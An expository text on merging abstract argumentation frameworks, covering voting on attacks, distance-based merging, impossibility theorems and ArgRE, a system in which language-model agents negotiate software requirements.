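No reviewer's graph contains a circle, so each has only one evaluation. Each attack appears in two of the three graphs, so a majority vote on attacks produces the circle from the love triangle, where no argument can be accepted. Each argument is also accepted by two reviewers, so a majority vote on verdicts accepts all three, even though a majority supports every attack between them. All the reviewers think exactly two studies are reliable, but neither vote gives that result.

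The circle is Condorcet's paradox again. If we read "A attacks B" as "A ranks above B", the reviewers rank A, B and C just as Condorcet's three voters ranked x, y and z. A voter who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, but reviewer 1 draws no attack from A to C. If we add the missing attack to each graph, each reviewer accepts only one study, and no two accept the same one. The vote on attacks still gives the circle, but the vote on verdicts now rejects all three studies by two votes to one. Endriss and Grandi (2016) developed a general theory of combining graphs that covers both rankings and argumentation frameworks.

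### Voting on attacks

*Aggregation of Attack Relations* (Tohmé, Bodanza and Simari, 2008) applies voting theory to this problem. Under its *qualified voting*, the group accepts an attack from x to y if more agents draw it than draw the reverse attack, more draw it than draw no attack between x and y, and every member of a chosen subgroup draws it, which gives each of those members a veto.

When an agent has a veto, every attack in the group's graph also appears in that agent's graph. So if no agent's graph has a circle, the group's graph has none either. But the choice of who gets the veto decides which studies the group trusts. If reviewer 1 has it, the group rejects C → A and keeps the other two attacks, so it ends up with his graph. If reviewer 2 has it, the group ends up with hers.

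The rule also handles mutual attacks badly. If every agent submits the Nixon diamond, A ⇄ B, neither attack has more supporters than its reverse. The group then accepts neither attack, and so accepts both arguments.

A rule is *independent* if its decision on an attack depends only on which agents draw that attack, and *neutral* if it treats all attacks alike. In *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Chen and Endriss (2017) prove that if there are at least as many arguments as agents, any independent and neutral rule that never creates a circle from circle-free graphs must give at least one agent a veto.

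The example of the three reviewers shows why. Under an independent and neutral rule, whether the group accepts an attack depends only on which agents draw it. A set of agents is *winning* if the group accepts an attack drawn by exactly those agents. If nobody has a veto, each reviewer is left out of some winning set. Suppose a winning set without reviewer 1 draws C → A, one without reviewer 2 draws A → B, and one without reviewer 3 draws B → C. No reviewer draws all three attacks, so no individual graph contains a circle, but the group accepts all three, which form one. With majority voting, this construction gives the original example.

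A rule that is not neutral can prevent a circle of attacks without giving any reviewer a veto. If A is the newest study and C the oldest, the reviewers could ignore any criticism of a newer study by an older one and vote on the rest. All remaining attacks then point from newer to older studies, so they cannot form a circle. But the reviewers would have to ignore C → A even if they all thought it sound.

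### Finding the closest graph

Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues (2007), in *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems*, look for the graph closest to the agents' graphs. They measure the distance between two graphs mainly by how many attacks must be added or deleted to turn one into the other.

One option is to choose the graph with the smallest total distance to the agents' graphs. If all agents know the same arguments, this amounts to a majority vote on each attack, because including an attack adds 1 to the total for every agent who did not draw it, and leaving it out adds 1 for every agent who did. The circle is at distance 1 from each reviewer's graph, for a total of 3, whereas reviewer 1's own graph has a total of 0 + 2 + 2 = 4.

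The group can also minimise the largest distance, so that no agent is too far from the result. The *leximax* version breaks ties by the second-largest distance, then the third, and so on. For the reviewers, both versions also select the circle. But in a four-agent example from Coste-Marquis and colleagues, two graphs have the same total distance, 6.5, while the largest distance is 2 for one and 3 for the other. Minimising the total selects both graphs, while leximax selects only the first.

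Coste-Marquis and colleagues suggest that one could allow only circle-free graphs. The three graphs that the reviewers submitted then tie with a total of 4. When graphs tie, the group can accept an argument if it belongs to an extension of every tied graph, of at least half of them, or of at least one. Under the first standard, the group accepts no study. Under the second, it accepts each study separately but no two of them together. This is the same result as the vote on verdicts without the contradiction, but the group still doesn't know which studies to use.

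The method is more useful when agents know different arguments. Suppose agent 1 knows that a and b attack each other, while agent 2 does not know a but knows that b attacks c and c attacks d. No vote on the agents' verdicts could accept c, because only agent 2 knows c and agent 2 rejects it. But agent 1 knows that a attacks b, which defends c, and no agent disputes that attack. Coste-Marquis and colleagues therefore extend each agent's graph with the arguments that the others know before merging the graphs. An agent adopts an unfamiliar attack if everyone who knows both arguments agrees on it. Otherwise, the agent is recorded as not knowing whether the attack holds, which is treated as halfway between including it and leaving it out. The merged graph contains a ⇄ b → c → d, and c belongs to one of its two preferred extensions.

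### Merging the extensions

A third approach starts from the agents' verdicts. In *A tool for merging extensions of abstract argumentation frameworks*, Delobelle and Mailly compute the extensions of each agent's graph, look for the sets of arguments closest to those extensions, and construct one or more graphs with those sets as extensions. The group can also restrict which sets are allowed.

The reviewers' extensions are {A, C}, {A, B} and {B, C}. If the distance between two sets is the number of arguments on which they differ, {A, B, C} is at distance 1 from each extension. Its total of 3 is the lowest possible, so the result is again the majority's verdict. {A, B, C} is an extension of only one graph on these three arguments, the one with no attacks. Merging the extensions therefore discards all three criticisms, which merging the graphs keeps.

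We could forbid the group from accepting all three studies. The reviewers' own extensions would then tie for closest, but no graph has exactly these three as its preferred extensions. In such a graph, no two of the arguments could conflict, and each extension would have to defend its members, so all three arguments together would form a larger admissible set. *Merging of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* treats this approach in general and finds that getting a single graph as the result is a subtle problem.

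### What should a merging rule guarantee?

Paul Dunne, Pierre Marquis and Michael Wooldridge proposed a list of conditions in 2012 but did not check existing rules against it. Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic did that in 2015, in *On the Aggregation of Argumentation Frameworks*, and added some conditions of their own. The table shows a selection.

| Condition | Least total distance | Leximax | Qualified voting |
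|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are interchangeable | yes | yes | no |
| If all agents submit one graph, it is the result | yes | yes | no |
| The group keeps attacks that everyone draws | yes | yes | no |
| The group keeps attacks that a majority draws | yes | no | no |
| The group adds no attack that nobody drew | yes | yes | yes |
| If each agent can accept something, so can the group | no | no | only under grounded semantics |
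| The group keeps an extension that all agents share | no | no | no |
| The group accepts an argument that all agents accept | no | no | no |

The reviewers' full comparison uses 23 conditions. Minimising the total distance meets nine, leximax meets eight, and qualified voting meets four, two of those only under grounded semantics. The reviewers show how minimising the total distance fails the condition that the group be able to accept something.

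Delobelle and colleagues blame the rules for some of these failures and the conditions for others. In one of their examples, three agents consider five arguments. All agree that b attacks a, and each adds one attack on b, from c, d or e respectively. Each agent therefore accepts a, c, d and e and rejects b. A majority vote keeps only the attack from b to a, so the group accepts b and rejects a, the opposite of what every agent thinks. They consider this the right result because two of the three agents reject each attack on b, so each of those attacks is probably a mistake. They add that the case is even clearer with 100 agents, when 99 reject each attack.

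We can test this judgement on a trial. Let a be the claim that the suspect is innocent and b a witness's testimony against him. Three jurors agree that the witness had been drinking, that she dislikes the suspect, and that she was standing far away. Each juror thinks only one of these facts discredits her, and each picks a different one. A majority vote on each attack rejects all three, so her testimony stands and the jury convicts a man whom every juror would acquit. Delobelle and colleagues' reasoning is persuasive if a lone objection is likely to be an error. It is less persuasive if one juror may have noticed something the others missed, or if the three facts together create more doubt than any of them does alone.

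They conclude that conditions on attacks and conditions on extensions are partly incompatible, and that each kind needs its own list. They also propose rules that weight each attack by the number of agents who draw it. The rule they find most convincing keeps the majority's attacks, then removes the set with the smallest total weight that leaves something to accept. In the reviewers' case, the rule can remove any one of the three attacks, which gives the three original extensions. It then compares these extensions by how strongly they attack one another. If we add up the weights, {A, C} beats {A, B} by 4 to 2, {A, B} beats {B, C} by the same margin, and {B, C} beats {A, C}, so the comparison is also circular.

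### Which agreements survive

*Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, a longer version of Chen and Endriss's paper, examines which rules preserve features that all the agents' graphs share. It considers independent rules that keep every attack that all agents draw and add only attacks that at least one agent draws. The table combines the results of both versions. The results that require a veto also assume neutrality and at least as many arguments as agents. Those that require a dictator, an agent whose graph the group copies, need at least four or five arguments.

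| What all the agents' graphs have in common | What it takes to preserve it |
|---|---|
| A set is conflict-free | any of these rules |
| A set is admissible | the union of all attacks, if the rule also treats agents alike and extra support never harms an attack |
| A set is a stable extension | the union of all attacks is enough |
| There are no circles | an agent with a veto |
| The grounded extension is not empty | an agent with a veto |
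| The ideal extension is not empty | a dictator |
| Every preferred extension is stable | a dictator |
| An argument is accepted | a dictator |
| A set is a grounded, ideal, complete, preferred or semi-stable extension | a dictator |

The result about accepted arguments holds for both credulous and sceptical acceptance under all six semantics that Chen and Endriss consider. The proof needs only two small graphs. A set of agents is winning if its support is enough for an attack. Neutrality, which Chen and Endriss derive from the other conditions, means the same sets are winning for every attack.

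For the first graph, let every agent draw z → y. They may also draw y → x, x → z and w → y. An agent accepts x unless they draw y → x and x → z without w → y, which leaves x, z and y in a circle. Let K and L be two winning sets. Suppose the members of K draw y → x, the members of L draw x → z, and those in both draw w → y. Every agent then accepts x, so the group must too. Since the group accepts y → x and x → z, it must also accept w → y. The overlap of two winning sets is therefore a winning set.

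In the second graph, every agent draws y → x. The members of some set K draw w → y, and everyone else draws z → y. Again every agent accepts x, so the group's graph must include w → y or z → y to defend x. Therefore K is winning or the set of all agents outside K is.

So for each agent, either that agent alone is winning or all the others together are. If no agent were winning alone, every set that leaves out just one agent would be winning, and so would the overlap of all these sets. But that overlap is empty, and the empty set cannot be winning because the rule adds no attack that nobody drew. So some agent is winning alone. Every winning set contains this agent, because the overlap between the set and the agent is also winning and so cannot be empty. Every set that contains the agent is winning, because the remaining agents do not include this agent and so cannot be winning. The group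 therefore accepts exactly the attacks that this agent draws.

With three arguments, a strict majority vote preserves acceptance under grounded semantics. The reviewers are not a counterexample, because there is no study that all three accept. The vote can still fail to preserve a whole extension. If there are two agents, and one draws A → B → C while the other draws C → B → A, both accept exactly A and C. Each arrow has only one vote, which is not a strict majority, so the group's graph has no attacks and the group accepts B as well.

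An independent rule that treats agents alike can preserve only some of these features. The union preserves admissible sets and stable extensions because it keeps every attack that an agent relied on. In the trial, it keeps all three objections to the witness, and the jury acquits. But Coste-Marquis and colleagues point out that under this rule a single agent can impose an attack that 999 others reject. The opposite rule keeps only the attacks that everyone draws. This gives every agent a veto, so the rule preserves the absence of circles and a non-empty grounded extension, but in the trial it drops all three objections and the jury convicts.

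Another way out is to give up independence. For example, the group can choose, from all graphs without circles, the one closest to the agents' graphs. The result then never has circles, but according to Chen and Endriss, such distance-based rules are computationally intractable.

### ArgRE: software agents that negotiate requirements

*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Dung's semantics to settle conflicts between agents that negotiate software requirements. The agents are language models, each prompted to pursue one goal: safety, efficiency, low energy use, security and privacy, or legal and ethical responsibility. A sixth agent coordinates them. ArgRE builds one graph from the record of the negotiation instead of merging separate graphs, so the agents' disagreements appear as attacks between arguments.

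The agents negotiate in pairs, usually for three rounds. They make proposals, criticise them and submit refined versions, and another language model extracts these contributions as arguments. Three fixed rules supply the attacks:

- a critique attacks the proposal it criticises;
- a refinement attacks the earlier proposal it replaces;
- a refinement attacks the critique it answers.

A language model can add attacks between arguments from different negotiations, but only if its stated confidence is at least 0.85. In the main experiments it added none. When Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.50, it added 18 in the self-driving car case alone.

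ArgRE resembles the union in that one critique is enough to create an attack, whatever the other agents think of it. The attacks also depend on the order of the discussion, since a final refinement may have no attackers because the negotiation has ended, even if another agent would have objected to it.

In one case, the agents discuss how quickly a self-driving car must combine its sensor data. The safety agent proposes up to 500 milliseconds (a1). The efficiency agent objects that the car has only 30 (a2). The safety agent replies with a fast check and a slower one (a3), the efficiency agent asks for further conditions (a4), and the safety agent includes them (a5). The efficiency agent then accepts (a6). The attacks are:

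- a2 → a1, a3 → a1 and a3 → a2;
- a4 → a3, a5 → a3 and a5 → a4;
- a6 → a2.

Nothing attacks a5 or a6, so both are in, and a2, a3 and a4 are out. a1 then has no accepted attacker, so the grounded extension is {a1, a5, a6}. The original proposal is reinstated even though its author replaced it twice. Cheng and colleagues say that a later step merges a1 into a5 and keeps it as a record of the original aim. An attack from a5 to a1 would have excluded a1. The result also depends on the attack a6 → a2, which does not follow from the three rules. Without that attack, a2 is in and a1 is out.

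The system computes the grounded extension or the preferred extensions. If there are several preferred extensions, it takes the arguments they share or chooses the extension with the highest total priority. It then keeps the accepted proposals and refinements as requirements and drops the critiques.

Cheng and colleagues tested ArgRE three times on each of five projects, including a cash machine and a library system. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The comparison included a version of ArgRE that combined requirements by priority without an argumentation graph. It also included the team's own reimplementations of two other multi-agent systems, MARE (2024) and iReDev (2025), neither of which uses argumentation semantics.

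| Measure | MARE | iReDev | ArgRE without argumentation | ArgRE, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to the agents' first proposals | 89.0% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Applicable clauses of standards covered | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% | 84.7% |
| Quality of justification (1 to 5) | – | – | 3.07 | 4.32 |

The large lead over MARE and iReDev cannot come from argumentation, because the version without it does at least as well on both measures. Adding argumentation lowers the coverage of standards by 13.5 percentage points, although the difference is not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues explain that ArgRE drops proposals that later ones replace. If the replacement does not repeat a detail that a standard requires, the detail is lost, which is a serious problem for safety-critical software.

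The justification scores come from three raters who judged 21 requirements that both versions had produced. The raters saw the graph and a record of how each requirement was accepted for ArgRE, but only the final list for the other version. The result shows that some explanation is better than none, but not that an argumentation graph explains decisions better than, say, a written summary. The raters also agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). ArgRE could reconstruct the full path back to the original proposal for only 41 per cent of the accepted requirements.

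In the main experiments, no graph had a cycle, so the grounded and preferred extensions were always the same. Cheng and colleagues then added a round in which agents from different pairs could criticise each other's accepted proposals, which created mutual attacks. On average, the grounded extension had 9.6 arguments and covered 78.3 per cent of the applicable clauses, while the preferred extension had 13.4 and covered 86.2 per cent. In the self-driving car case, the efficiency agent's fast sensor check conflicted with the energy agent's limit on power. Grounded semantics accepted neither and left the conflict for a person to resolve. Preferred semantics, with efficiency ranked above energy use, kept the fast check and postponed the power limit.
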